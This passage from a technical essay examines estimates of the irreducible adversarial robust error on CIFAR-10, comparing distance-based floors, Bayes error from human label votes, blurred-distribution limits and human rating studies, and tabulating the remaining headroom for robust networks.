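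The team acknowledges that its measurements do not establish perfect robustness for the underlying distribution. It argues that images close to another class must be rare, because the test set contained none, and that high robust accuracy should therefore be possible. The Gaussian example weakens this argument, because no sampled image there has a close neighbour in the other class, yet an attack within the budget can still make the classes hard to tell apart. Whether something similar happens with photographs depends on unsampled images.

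Training results don't settle the matter either. One of the team's adversarially trained networks resisted attack on about 93% of the CIFAR-10 training images but only 43.5% of the test images. Yang and colleagues blame the training methods, and they narrowed the gap with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Dropout cut the gap for their most robust network from 42.7 to 26.5 percentage points, but robust accuracy on test images rose by only 3.7 points. The rest of the change came from lower accuracy on training images. Better methods have since raised robust test accuracy to about 75%, so much of the original gap was avoidable. The remaining gap could come from the training methods or from classes that overlap in the population, since a network that memorizes its training images will do worse on new ones in both cases.

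### Bounds for whole populations

Some of the theory does apply to populations. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) gives the exact floor for several one-dimensional distributions by constructing the best pairing explicitly, much as in the example with classes A and B. Dohmatob's bounds also apply to whole distributions, including high-dimensional ones.

García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) handle more than two classes in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*. They use a version of optimal transport that matches images from many classes at once and applies to continuous distributions as well as finite datasets. They also found that one can safely ignore the largest groups of overlapping images, consistent with Dai and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification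 with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends such bounds to other ways of scoring a classifier.

To compute a floor from any of these formulas, a researcher needs the distribution of each class. This is known exactly for Gaussian data, but for photographs there is only a sample. Treating the sample as the distribution again gives a floor of zero at 8/255. Any higher estimate requires an assumption about which unseen pictures lie between the sampled ones and which classes they belong to.

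## The floor computed from blurred distributions and human label votes

The error floor computed from distances between images is zero at 8/255 because the calculation treats every label as certain and the space between images as empty. Other researchers treat the class of an image as often uncertain. They measure this uncertainty from people's votes, or model it by spreading each image over the images around it. Spreading gave a published limit of 67.49% on accuracy under attack for CIFAR-10, which trained networks already appear to exceed.

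### Bayes error from people's votes

A soft label records how several people's votes for one image divide among the classes. If the shares equal the true class probabilities, the best answer is the class with the largest share, and it is wrong with a probability of one minus that share. The Bayes error is the average over all images:

$$R^*=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[1-\max_k\,p(k\mid x)\Big]$$

Suppose that ten people label each of four images.

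| Votes | Largest share | Unavoidable error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ship | 100% | 0% |
| 9 cat, 1 dog | 90% | 10% |
| 6 horse, 3 deer, 1 dog | 60% | 40% |
| 10 frog | 100% | 0% |

The average is 12.5%, so a classifier scored against a randomly chosen voter's answer will be wrong at least that often on these images.

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) introduced this estimate for two classes, where it is the average of each image's smaller class share. The calculation uses neither a classifier nor the images themselves, so the 3,072 dimensions that cause trouble for distance-based floors don't affect it. With exact shares, 10,000 images put the estimate within 0.7 percentage points of the Bayes error with 95% confidence.

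But a handful of votes doesn't give exact shares. If a picture is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, its unavoidable error is 50%. Ten votes will often split 6 to 4 or 7 to 3 by chance, and the estimate always counts the smaller side as the error. On average, the estimate is 37.7% with ten votes and 44.4% with fifty. For a picture with true probabilities of 90% and 10%, ten votes already give an almost unbiased estimate, because the less likely class rarely gets the most votes.

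Ishida and colleagues proved that this bias disappears as the number of votes grows, but their guarantee is weak for realistic numbers of votes and images. For 10,000 images with 50 votes each, it allows a bias of up to 55.7 percentage points, as Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) calculated in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*. They proved a limit of 0.28 points for the same case, and showed that the bias can only make the estimate too low and shrinks quickly when most images clearly belong to a single class each.

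That limit assumes the Bayes error is at most 0.05%, the error of a strong network on the original labels. People's votes may be less predictable than those labels. If the Bayes error for the votes were 1%, the same formula would allow a bias of about 1.4 points.

### What the CIFAR-10H voters saw

The votes for CIFAR-10 come from CIFAR-10H, a dataset released in 2019 with 47 to 63 human labels for each of the 10,000 test images. The voters disagreed on more than a third of the images.

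Ishida and colleagues merged the ten classes into two groups in four ways, such as animals against artifacts, and estimated the Bayes error of each task from the votes. They compared these estimates with the errors of four trained networks. The best network, a vision transformer, had an error below the estimated Bayes error on all four tasks, which should be impossible.

The team first suspected that the network had overfitted to the test set, which contains some duplicates of training images. They tested the network on a version without the duplicates and on a newly collected test set. Its error rose, especially on the new images, but stayed below the estimated Bayes error.

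The more likely explanation is that the two sets of labels were based on different information. The CIFAR-10 team searched the web for terms such as "frog", shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, and asked people to remove the mislabelled ones. The original label therefore reflects both the search and the full-size picture. The CIFAR-10H voters saw only the small picture and had to choose among ten classes. A blurry frog might get 30 votes for "frog" and 20 for "bird", even though its original label is almost certainly right.

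When Ishida and colleagues scored the transformer against labels drawn at random from the votes, its error equaled or slightly exceeded the estimated Bayes error. The votes therefore give a sensible floor for predicting what people will say about a small picture, but too high a floor for predicting the original label, which AutoAttack uses.

Ushio and colleagues tried to correct the votes with isotonic calibration. In the two-class task of separating animals from vehicles, this procedure replaces each image's share of "animal" votes with a new value. It chooses the values that best fit the original labels, provided that an image with a larger share never gets a lower value than one with a smaller share. Suppose that 200 images each received between 60 and 70% "animal" votes, but all 200 were originally labeled as animals. The procedure would raise their values to about 100%, and the images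 would no longer add to the estimated Bayes error.

This correction works if the voters put the images in roughly the right order, even if they were too hesitant about all of them. On CIFAR-10, it removed most of the overestimate. The mathematical guarantee is much looser than this result because its margin of error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of images. For 10,000 images, the margin is 4.6 percentage points times an unspecified constant, far more than the Bayes error. The method also handles only two classes, so it does not yet provide a corrected figure for the ten-class test.

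Votes on unaltered images don't measure how much uncertainty an attack adds. One could instead collect soft labels for attacked images, and the Livermore study's three human answers per image are a very small version of this. Three votes are too few for a good estimate. For an image halfway between two classes, the estimated unavoidable error would average 25%, although the true value is 50%.

The estimate would also miss the most clearly deceptive images, and collecting more votes would not fix this. If fifty people all see a dog in an attacked picture of a horse, the soft label puts all its weight on "dog" and the picture adds nothing to the estimated Bayes error, but "dog" still counts as wrong under AutoAttack. Such images are among the best reasons to think that some robust error is irreducible. Including them would require the probability of the original class given the attacked picture,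 which people's votes measure only indirectly.

### How blurring raises the Bayes error

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) modelled the effect of a perturbation budget mathematically, without collecting new votes. They spread the probability of each image evenly over its perturbation ball and gave every picture in the ball that image's label. This spreading is a convolution, equivalent to adding uniform random noise to every image. Where the balls around images from two classes overlap, the class becomes uncertain.

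In the earlier one-dimensional example, class A runs from 0 to 1 and class B from 1.1 to 2.1. After noise of up to ±0.1, class A reaches 1.1 and class B starts at 1.0, so they overlap from 1.0 to 1.1. Both densities are low there. They cross at 1.05, where each is a quarter of its full height, and the area under the lower one is a triangle:

$$\text{Bayes error after blurring}=\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times 0.1\times 0.25\approx 0.6\%$$

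The first ½ is the share of each class, and the rest is the area of the triangle. Before blurring, the Bayes error was zero.

Zhang and Sun proved that blurring cannot lower the Bayes error. A classifier given only the blurred picture must assign the same label to every original that could have produced it, so it can't do better than a classifier given the original. How much the error rises depends on the shape of the classes. With a budget of 0.15, it rose from 8.54% to 9.24% on an artificial two-dimensional dataset of two interlocking crescents, and from 5.39% to 9.66% on another whose density changes more sharply from place to place.

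### Random noise and deliberate attacks

In the same one-dimensional example, a worst-case attack with a budget of 0.1 forces an error of 5%, eight times as much as the noise does. This is because the attacker can always move an A from 0.95 to 1.05, while random noise moves it that far only at its most extreme value. Usually the noise leaves the point well inside its own class or pushes it further from the other one.

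The difference is much larger for images. Consider a classifier that adds up all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and checks whether the sum is positive. An attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon$ can shift every value in the same direction and change the sum by $3072\,\varepsilon$. Independent noise mostly cancels out, and the standard deviation of its effect on the sum is

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt3}=32\,\varepsilon$$

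The attack is therefore 96 times as strong as typical noise of the same size. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes, an attack with a budget of 0.03 raises the lowest possible error from 0.3% to 13%, while uniform noise of up to ±0.03 leaves it at 0.3%.

The Bayes error after blurring is a valid lower bound on robust Bayes error, because an attacker who picks the worst change causes at least as much error as one who picks at random. The bound is very weak in high dimensions.

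Zhang and Sun make a stronger claim, that training for robustness amounts to fitting the blurred distribution. Their proof starts from the share of each ball that the classifier labels correctly and rounds it down, so that 100% counts as one and anything less as zero. This rounding makes the requirement worst-case. Blurring corresponds to the average without rounding, so the proof doesn't establish that the two goals are the same.

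### From blurred classes to a limit on certified accuracy

Zhang and Sun wanted to explain why certified accuracy was improving slowly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a program has proved the network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. It can't exceed true robust accuracy, and it can be lower because a proof can fail even when the network is robust.

Since the blurred Bayes error alone gives a weak limit, their calculation adds a margin around the borders between classes:

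1. Blur the classes and find the most likely class at each point. This divides the space of images into regions with borders between them.
2. Count every point within the perturbation budget of a border as an error.
3. At all other points, count the probability that the label is not the most likely class.

With $q$ for the blurred distribution and $K$ for the points near a border, the estimated irreducible error is

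$$\zeta=\int_{K}q(x)\,dx+\int_{\text{outside }K}\Big(1-\max_k q(k\mid x)\Big)\,q(x)\,dx$$

and the limit on accuracy is $1-\zeta$. For the crescents, whose distribution is known exactly, $\zeta$ is 14.28%, so the limit is 85.72%. A network that the team trained for certified robustness reached 84.24%, which is close to the limit and below it.

For CIFAR-10, the calculation gave an upper limit of 67.49% on certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the standard budget. Certified accuracy had risen from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, so the result seemed to leave future methods less than five percentage points of possible improvement.

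The team also considered a stricter definition of robustness, in which the classifier must give each picture in the ball its own true class. The classifier would no longer have to answer "horse" for a picture that now shows a dog, as it does in the benchmark. But any picture with an uncertain label would then make robustness impossible for every image near it. The crescents overlap slightly almost everywhere, and the accuracy of the team's network fell from 84.24% to less than one in ten million when they checked enough neighbouring points. On CIFAR-10, their network's accuracy fell from 60.12% to 54.26%. The limit of 67.49% uses the ordinary definition, with the original label throughout the ball.

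### Networks above the limit

The formula for $\zeta$ does not depend on the method used to prove that a network is robust. If 67.49% were a limit on certified accuracy for every method, including one that certifies every robust image, it would also limit robust accuracy. But the best networks in the standard test score above 67.49% with a perturbation budget four times as large.

| Result on CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy |
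|---|---|---|
| Limit from Zhang and Sun | 2/255 | 67.49% |
| Best certified accuracy by 2023 | 2/255 | 62.84% |
| Livermore network under AutoAttack | 8/255 | 73.71% |
| Largest transformer of Wu and colleagues under AutoAttack | 8/255 | 74.97% |

A network's robust accuracy cannot fall when the budget shrinks, because every change of up to 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255. AutoAttack's figures are upper bounds, so in principle the Livermore network's true accuracy at 2/255 could still be below 67.49%. But then at least 622 of the 7,371 images that survived AutoAttack would need a successful perturbation of 2/255 or less, and all four attacks would have had to miss those perturbations while searching a ball that contained them. This seems very unlikely for a network with ordinary adversarial training and no known features that hide its weaknesses from attacks.

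The limit is almost certainly wrong as a statement about what the data allow. The certified record in the table is consistent with it, and a future certified network could stay below it simply because proofs are difficult.

One reason is that the formula is not a true lower bound on error. It measures how many blurred points lie near a border, but the test attacks the original images. In the one-dimensional example with a budget of 0.1, the border is at 1.05, and the formula counts the blurred points between 0.95 and 1.15. They make up 5.6% of the total, but a classifier with that border has a robust error of only 5%. With a budget of 0.05, the formula gives 1.25%, but the same classifier makes no mistakes. Blurring moves some points closer to the border before the formula adds the attacker's margin, so the formula counts part of the perturbation twice.

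The formula also uses only the border that is best against random noise, but a floor for all classifiers has to consider every possible border, because another one may resist attacks better. Suppose class A is nine times as common as class B and the budget is again 0.1. The best border against noise is at 1.09, where an attack causes errors on 1.8% of the original points. Moving the border to 1.1 lowers this to 1%.

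These faults are modest in one dimension, and it isn't clear how much they contribute for CIFAR-10. The estimate of the class distributions is probably a larger problem there. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a bump of probability around each sample image and adds up the bumps. If the bumps are narrow, the classes hardly overlap at 2/255 and the floor is close to zero, but widening them raises the floor because the bump around a dog image then reaches the nearest cat images.

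The real images give little guidance on how wide the bumps should be. The closest pair of training images from different classes that Yang and colleagues found would meet only at a budget of about 27/255, more than 13 times the budget used for the 67.49% figure. Nearly all of the overlap in the calculation must therefore come from the shape and width of the bumps. A smooth density works well for two-dimensional crescents, but in 3,072 dimensions it can assign probability to cats and dogs in places where no such photographs exist.

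Zhang and Sun's estimates of ordinary Bayes error are consistent with this. Using Ishida and colleagues' method, they estimated the error at between 3.1% and 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. An error of several percent is too high for CIFAR-10's original labels, on which the best classifiers make almost no mistakes, but it may be reasonable for predicting the labels that CIFAR-10H voters chose.

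### When a few failures are allowed

In *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, Zhang and Sun (2024) then asked what happens if a classifier may fail on a small part of each ball. They count an image as correct if the classifier labels it correctly and changes its answer on at most a share $\kappa$ of random images in the ball. In most of their experiments, $\kappa$ is 10%.

They proved that the best classifier under this rule gives each picture the most common answer in the ball around it. Any network can be used to approximate this classifier by running it on many noisy copies of a picture and taking its most common answer. With 100 noisy copies per CIFAR-10 image at 2/255, this voting raised the accuracy of a network trained with ordinary data augmentation from 76.07% to 81.38%. It barely changed the accuracy of the best network, which had been trained specifically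 for this kind of robustness (90.63% before and 90.77% after).

Voting also makes the classifier's answers change gradually from place to place. If at least 90% of a ball agrees on "dog", a small step can't suddenly make "cat" the most common answer, because the new ball shares most of its pictures with the old one. Zhang and Sun used this to show that the best classifier resists every change within a smaller ball around each image that passes. For an ℓ∞ budget $\varepsilon$ and images with $n$ values, the smaller budget is

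$$\varepsilon\,\big(1-(2\kappa)^{1/n}\big)$$

Any limit on worst-case accuracy for the smaller ball then also limits accuracy under the relaxed rule. With $\kappa$ = 10%, the smaller budget is 55% of the original in two dimensions but only 0.05% in 3,072 dimensions. For an original budget of 2/255, the smaller budget in 3,072 dimensions is about a thousandth of one brightness level.

The relaxed limit for CIFAR-10 is therefore much higher than 67.49%. The best network, at 90.63%, was only about 0.2 percentage points below it, which puts the limit at roughly 91%. Zhang and Sun found this encouraging because allowing a few failures seemed to recover most of the accuracy lost by requiring full robustness.

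But we can infer almost nothing from the 91% about the floor in the standard test, because the perturbations that AutoAttack finds can take up a tiny part of the ball. A network can therefore pass the relaxed test on an image and still fail under attack.

The figure also looks too low as a limit on the relaxed test itself. CIFAR-10 pixel values are whole numbers, so a ball around an image with a radius of a thousandth of a level contains no other image that the format can represent. The limit for such a small ball should be nearly equal to the limit on ordinary accuracy, which is close to 100% for the original labels. The gap of about nine points most likely comes from the estimated class probabilities, as it probably does in the stricter limit.

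The Livermore network could provide a direct check. It is 93.68% accurate on the 10,000 clean images and was trained to resist deliberate changes four times as large as the random noise in this test, which is at most 2/255. It would exceed 91% if the noise made it fail on fewer than about 270 of the images it classifies correctly, where failing means misclassifying more than a tenth of an image's noisy copies.

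## Where human error and irreducible error come apart

An estimate based on distances between CIFAR-10 images puts the irreducible robust error at zero. The human study found that the average person misread 9.5% of the attacked images and that 7.3% no longer showed their original class. Human error could be higher than irreducible error, because a classifier may be able to avoid some of the mistakes people make, or lower, because nobody designed those attacks to fool people.

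### People and networks on clean images

On unaltered images, human error is well above the lowest possible error. In *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Ho-Phuoc, 2018), 60 students labelled the CIFAR-10 test set after studying as many training images as they liked. Each student labelled 1,000 test images with no time limit, so every image received six labels. On average, the students labelled 93.91% of their images correctly.

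A crowd classifies images much more accurately than one person does. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected the CIFAR-10H votes from 2,571 online workers, who spent about four seconds on each image. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that the most common vote differed from the original label on only 0.8% of the images.

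| Who or what labelled the clean test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average student | 93.91% |
| Best student in each group of six, on average | 95.78% |
| Most common of about 50 votes | 99.2% |
| Most robust network in *VanillaBench* | 93.6% |
| Best network in *VanillaBench*, without adversarial training | 99.50% |

The best network listed in *VanillaBench* makes about 50 mistakes on the 10,000 images, and the average student would make about 609. Even the crowd of fifty people disagrees with the label used for scoring on about 80 images, so the network must match that label on at least 30 images where the crowd doesn't. Some of these labels may be right, but for images that are hard to recognize at 32 by 32 pixels. Others may be wrong in ways that a network can learn from similar mistakes in the training set.

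Networks can even be more accurate than the people who labelled their training images. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) describes three sets of human labels for the CIFAR-10 training images. The labels were only 81.9 to 82.8% accurate, and every network trained on such labels with methods designed for noisy data was more accurate than all three sets. This is possible because training can average out scattered mistakes. If 82 of 100 similar frog pictures are labelled "frog" and the other 18 labels are spread over several classes, "frog" is the best answer for all 100. These labellers also erred about three times as often as Ho-Phuoc's students, which shows how much human error depends on the procedure.

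Ho-Phuoc's six students mostly confused cats and dogs or deer and horses on the hardest images, which showed little sign of blur or noise. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports that the CIFAR-10H voters confused the same pairs. It also reports that eight networks all agreed on 83.5% of the images, while the voters all agreed on 35.7%. Much of that gap is probably due to group size, since there were about fifty voters, and Ho-Phuoc's smaller group of six all gave the correct answer on 79.3% of images.

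Ho-Phuoc suggests that networks may recognize some hard images by matching them to similar training images, while the students stopped practising early because most examples looked easy. Similarly, a network sees hundreds of millions of attacked images with their original labels during adversarial training, so it could learn that certain dog-like pictures usually started as horses, whereas people get almost no practice at this.

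However, an attacker can target any cue that a network relies on, so a network's advantage over people on clean images may disappear under attack. In a small test, Ho-Phuoc added random noise with a standard deviation of about 13 levels out of 255. The best network's accuracy fell from 96.96% to 60.90%, while one person labelled 90.10% of 1,000 noisy images correctly. The network had not trained on noisy images, so the result is weak evidence about today's robust networks, but it shows that a lead over people on clean images can disappear when the images change.

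### How a zero floor and 727 invalid images can both be right

The two estimates measure different things. Bartoldson and colleagues asked what an attacked picture looks like to people. Researchers who compute a lower bound on error from the distances between images check whether an attack can turn photographs of two classes into the same picture.

Suppose an attack turns a photograph of a horse into a convincing picture of a dog. A classifier that still answers "horse" is scored as correct. Giving that answer causes no errors on other photographs unless an attack can also turn a photograph of a dog into the same picture. Among the CIFAR-10 images that Yang and colleagues measured, no two from different classes are close enough for this at a perturbation size of 8/255. A classifier that stores all the photographs can therefore look up the nearest one and answer "horse", even when every person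 sees a dog.

This works because the attack leaves most of the pixel information in place. Every value is still within 8 levels of the original, but a person can't compare 3,072 values with a stored photograph. A classifier facing a new photograph has no stored original, so it would need a more general cue that the animal is a horse. The paddock behind the animal might be one, if horses appear in paddocks much more often than dogs do. The attacker can weaken such cues too, but can't raise a pixel value to hide one cue and also lower it to hide another.

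The Livermore study did not test whether a classifier could find such traces. A simple first test would be to run other robust networks on the 727 invalid pictures. If they often gave the original label, the pictures would have to contain some information about the class. Those networks might still fail when an attacker targeted them directly, so the result would not show that the errors are avoidable in the standard test.

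For the wider population of photographs, a convincing picture of a dog is a warning sign. If it could pass for a real photograph of a dog, then real dog photographs probably exist close to it, and a classifier can't be right on both the horse and those dogs. The cost depends on how the photographs pair up. Suppose that every one of the 284 or so deceptive images has a partner of another class that an attack could turn into the same picture:

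- If each has its own partner outside the group, every classifier fails on at least one image in each of 284 pairs. The unavoidable error is then at least 2.8% of all images.
- If the partners are themselves among the 284, there are only 142 pairs, and the figure is 1.4%.
- If many of the horses share one dog as their partner, a classifier can sacrifice the dog and get all those horses right, so the unavoidable error is smaller still.

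These figures are only illustrations, since nobody has found photographs of other classes that could end up identical to the 443 or so ambiguous images. If such photographs exist, some errors are unavoidable. If only horses could produce a given image, the best answer is "horse", however little the image looks like one. The human estimate of 7 to 10% therefore can't be read directly as a lower limit on error, and the estimate of zero from the distances can't rule out overlaps among photographs outside the dataset.

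### Whether the original label should still count

One may object that none of this matters if the picture now shows a dog, because "dog" is the sensible answer. A network shouldn't gain a point for "horse" just because it found a trace that people can't see. A network that learned to ignore such a visible change might also call a real dog a horse.

The reply is convincing if a label describes what a picture shows, but a label can also describe what was in front of the camera. Suppose a wildlife camera photographs a horse, and someone then alters the image file so that everyone who looks at it sees a dog. A system that labels the altered file "horse" is correct in the second sense. CIFAR-10's labels could be read either way, because they came partly from web searches for words such as "frog" and partly from people who checked the pictures.

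If people's answers help decide which responses count as correct, the share of invalid images measures how often the test's expected answer is wrong, and it doesn't matter whether a classifier could recover the original label. If the original label remains correct even when people answer differently, what matters is whether any classifier can recover it, and people's answers are at most indirect evidence of that.

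### What people's error would be if they were the target

Human error can also be too low, because the attack in the Livermore study searched for pictures that would fool a network. Let $h(x)$ be the answer that a person gives to a picture $x$, and assume that the person always gives the same picture the same answer. The person's own robust error is

$$H_{\varepsilon}=\Pr\big[\text{some }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\text{ gives }h(x+\delta)\neq y\big]$$

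Nobody has measured $H_{\varepsilon}$, but it is an upper bound on both robust Bayes error and the person's error on pictures made to fool a network. It bounds the first because a person is one possible classifier, and the second because those pictures are only a few of the ones in each perturbation ball. Neither of these two errors bounds the other, as the one-pixel example showed.

The 9.5% is probably too low even for the pictures in the study, because the calculation counts people as correct on the 7,371 images they never saw. We can roughly estimate the size of this error from the student data. The average student would make about 609 mistakes on the whole clean test set. By the earlier estimates, the Livermore raters made between 297 and 396 on the clean versions of the 2,629 images they saw. If they were as accurate overall as the average student, they would have made another 213 to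 312 mistakes on the remaining clean images, which would lower the accuracy estimate from 90.46% to between 87.3% and 88.3%. If they were as accurate as the best students, the estimate would be between 89.2% and 90.2%. Neither range includes any extra mistakes that attacks might cause on those 7,371 images.

An experiment by Reznik and colleagues shows how much worse a classifier can do when it is the target. They used four robust networks trained on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. For each pair, they searched an image generator's outputs for pictures that the two networks confidently put into different classes, such as lion and race car. They produced 1,008 of these controversial stimuli and asked 60 participants to choose between the two classes, with ten people judging each picture.

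Each of the four networks agreed with people 48.6 to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to target it, about what guessing would achieve. On pictures that targeted the other networks, agreement was 64.6 to 72.0%. Nobody knows whether people would do similarly worse on pictures designed to target them, but the gap between these results shows why testing with pictures aimed at a different target can give too optimistic a result.

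Reznik and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that biological vision may have its own weaknesses, which stay hidden because it is hard to target an individual observer. Their own search tried 22 candidate pictures per round for up to 500 rounds, so a similar search against one person could require 11,000 answers for a single picture.

### Where robust networks and people disagree

The study also included 17 other robust networks, which had no part in creating the pictures. Their answers matched an individual participant's 67.3% of the time on average, clearly less often than two participants agreed with each other (81.3%). Guessing would give 50%, so the networks shared some of people's category boundaries.

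When all ten participants gave the same answer, the four targeted networks still agreed with them only 45.3 to 54.5% of the time, so unclear pictures alone can't explain the gap. The team also simulated people whose choices followed one network's predictions, with realistic variation. That network agreed with the simulated people 85.5 to 87.9% of the time, even on pictures that targeted it, so the design didn't force the low agreement either.

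This is evidence that people and robust networks are not interchangeable. If their decision boundaries differ, each will misclassify some pictures that the other gets right. In that case, a person's error rate can't be used as the lowest error that a network could reach, even if the two numbers are close.

The study doesn't show how often people and networks disagree about slightly altered photographs, because the generator created its pictures from scratch without keeping them within 4/255 of any photograph. Adversarial training directly teaches a network to give stable answers only near photographs. A network could match people throughout the small region around each photograph and still disagree with them about a generated picture. The team also selected pictures that divided robust networks, so 67.3% probably understates agreement on ordinary images.

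Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more often. This is weak evidence, because 17 is too few to reveal a modest relationship. But a future network might score higher on the benchmark without making more human-like mistakes.

### Why the number of invalid images depends on the network

On average, any two of the 17 networks agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, about as often as a network agreed with a person. If networks also differ near photographs, attacks on different networks will produce different images. The count of 727 invalid images is therefore a result for AutoAttack and the Livermore network, not a fixed property of CIFAR-10.

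Three networks attacked on the same photographs with the same budget can differ widely in the share of their failures that are invalid. An ordinary network fails on nearly all the photographs, but the attack adds only a faint pattern, so people can still recognize almost every picture and the invalid share is close to zero. For the Livermore network, 27.7% of failures are invalid. A network with exactly the same boundaries as people would fail only on pictures that people also misread, so nearly all its failures would be invalid.

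Whether an altered image still matches its label also depends on the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues show a photograph of a horse that AutoAttack changed to look like a dog. The weaker attack used in their training procedure made the same photograph look like something between a dog and a horse. The network trains on such pictures with the label "horse", so invalid images can affect training as well as testing.

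This is a problem for the team's proposal to remove from the benchmark the images that AutoAttack can make invalid, because a list based on one network may not suit another. An attack on an ordinary network might leave the object in one of the 727 removed photographs clearly recognizable and still make the network name the wrong class. That would be a genuine mistake, but the shortened benchmark would not count it. The list could also miss images that become invalid only when someone attacks a different network. Having people check the images that the attack produces for each network would be fairer, but much slower than running AutoAttack.

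### Selection by failure

The raters saw only images that the Livermore network got wrong, which affects the mix of images in the study. As networks improve, they first stop failing on easy images, so difficult, invalid and mislabelled images make up a growing share of the remaining failures, even if their number never changes. If all 727 invalid images remained errors for a network with 90% robust accuracy, they would make up 73% of its 1,000 failures.

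Selecting images by failure can also hide invalid ones, since a picture that changed people's answers but not the network's would never have reached the raters. The same kind of selection affects comparisons between people and networks. Ho-Phuoc found that LeNet, a simple early network with 80.86% accuracy overall, beat people on images that at least half of the students had misread, but choosing images this way guarantees that people score poorly on them.

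Guo measured this selection effect for wrong labels, using clean images. Two teams had already relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, so Guo could check the original label of nearly every image that classifiers got wrong. By the main relabelling, 11.1% of all the labels were wrong. Sixty-six classifiers trained on ImageNet labels all failed on the same 1,892 images, and 61% of the labels on those images were wrong by the main relabelling, or 69% by the other.

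Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset, $f$ the share of images that every classifier fails on, and $c$ the share of wrongly labelled images that end up in this group. The share of wrong labels within the group is

$$\theta=\frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Guo's counts imply that all 66 classifiers missed the label on about 21% of the wrongly labelled ImageNet images, compared with 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones. Of all the images that every classifier missed, 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier could miss the label by naming another object in the picture.

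CIFAR-10 has far fewer wrong labels. Guo counted a label as wrong if the most common CIFAR-10H vote was for another class, which is the case for about 80 of the test images (0.8%). The strictest tests combined several linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the features of existing ImageNet networks. These tests left only 13 to 36 images that every probe got wrong, and about half of those images had wrong labels (7 of 13 in one case).

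For single classifiers with 92 to 94.5% accuracy on clean images, 5.0 to 6.5% of the failures had wrong labels. The Livermore network's clean accuracy is in this range, so if the same rate applies to its 632 errors on clean images, about 32 to 41 of them have wrong labels.

The 80 suspect labels could account for at most 3% of the network's 2,629 errors under attack and at most 11% of the 727 invalid images. Some of these labels may be right, because the voters saw only the small pictures. Wrong labels therefore can't explain most of the robust error on CIFAR-10. They would be a much bigger concern in a similar study of ImageNet, where more than 5,000 validation images have a wrong label before any attack.

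## How much robust error is left to remove

The Livermore network misclassifies 26.3% of the attacked CIFAR-10 test images. The 727 images that failed the raters' validity rule account for 7.3 points, and images that people could still label account for the other 19.0. If the network also classified those 19.0 points of images correctly, its robust accuracy would be 92.7%.

The study's averages imply that a typical rater recognized about 1,574 of the 1,902 valid images (15.7 points) and misread about 328 (3.3 points). The 15.7 points are the network's clearest shortfall, because an ordinary viewer can name the object in these images and the network can't.

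### Headroom under each estimate

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in *VanillaBench*, which catalogued the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026, is a modified version of the Livermore network. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the Livermore network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% without retraining it. That leaves a robust error of 24.7%, and the amount that can still be removed is this figure minus an error floor.

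| Source of the floor | Floor | Headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between CIFAR-10 images | 0% | 24.7 points |
| Invalid images in the human study | 7.3% | 17.5 points |
| Average person's error in the human study | 9.5% | 15.2 points |
| Scaling curve, multiplicative fit | about 11.2% | 13.5 points |
| Scaling curve, additive fit | about 14.2% | 10.5 points |
| Blurred distributions (at 2/255) | 32.5% | none |

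The floors for the scaling curves include one extra point because AutoAttack is stronger than the attack used for the curves. The best networks have already passed the limit in the last row.

The two rows from the human study assume that the modified network fails on as many invalid images as the original did. This is more plausible than for most networks, because the two share the same trained parameters. But the modified network gets 157 more images right, and some of these may be among the 727 invalid images. If all of them were, only 570 would remain, and the headroom would be 19.0 points instead of 17.5. AutoAttack also generates new images when it attacks the modified network, and the raters' count doesn't include those.

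The assumption is weaker for a network with a different design. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer has almost the same robust error (25.0%) as the modified Livermore network, but it misclassifies only 4.2% of the clean images, while the Livermore network misclassifies 6.4%. The two networks must therefore fail on somewhat different images.

The rows also measure different things. The headroom of 15.2 points is the gap to an average person, and a good classifier might do better than that person. The scaling rows show how much more error the Livermore training method could remove with perfect training images and unlimited compute. With images about as good as the best available ones, the same curves predict a further reduction of only about 7.5 and 3 points, so most of the possible improvement would have to come from better data or other methods. Scaling alone would need around $10^{30}$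 operations to approach human accuracy.

### Whether the record will hold

According to VanillaBench, the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the record had stood for about two years by mid-2026. Wu and colleagues got 74.97% in their own AutoAttack run, just below the record.

A network passes an image through many channels, each of which responds to some feature of the picture. Amini and colleagues ran the whole training set through the network and recorded the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel. They then added a step before every activation function (the nonlinear part of a layer) that replaces values close to the mean with the mean itself:

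$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

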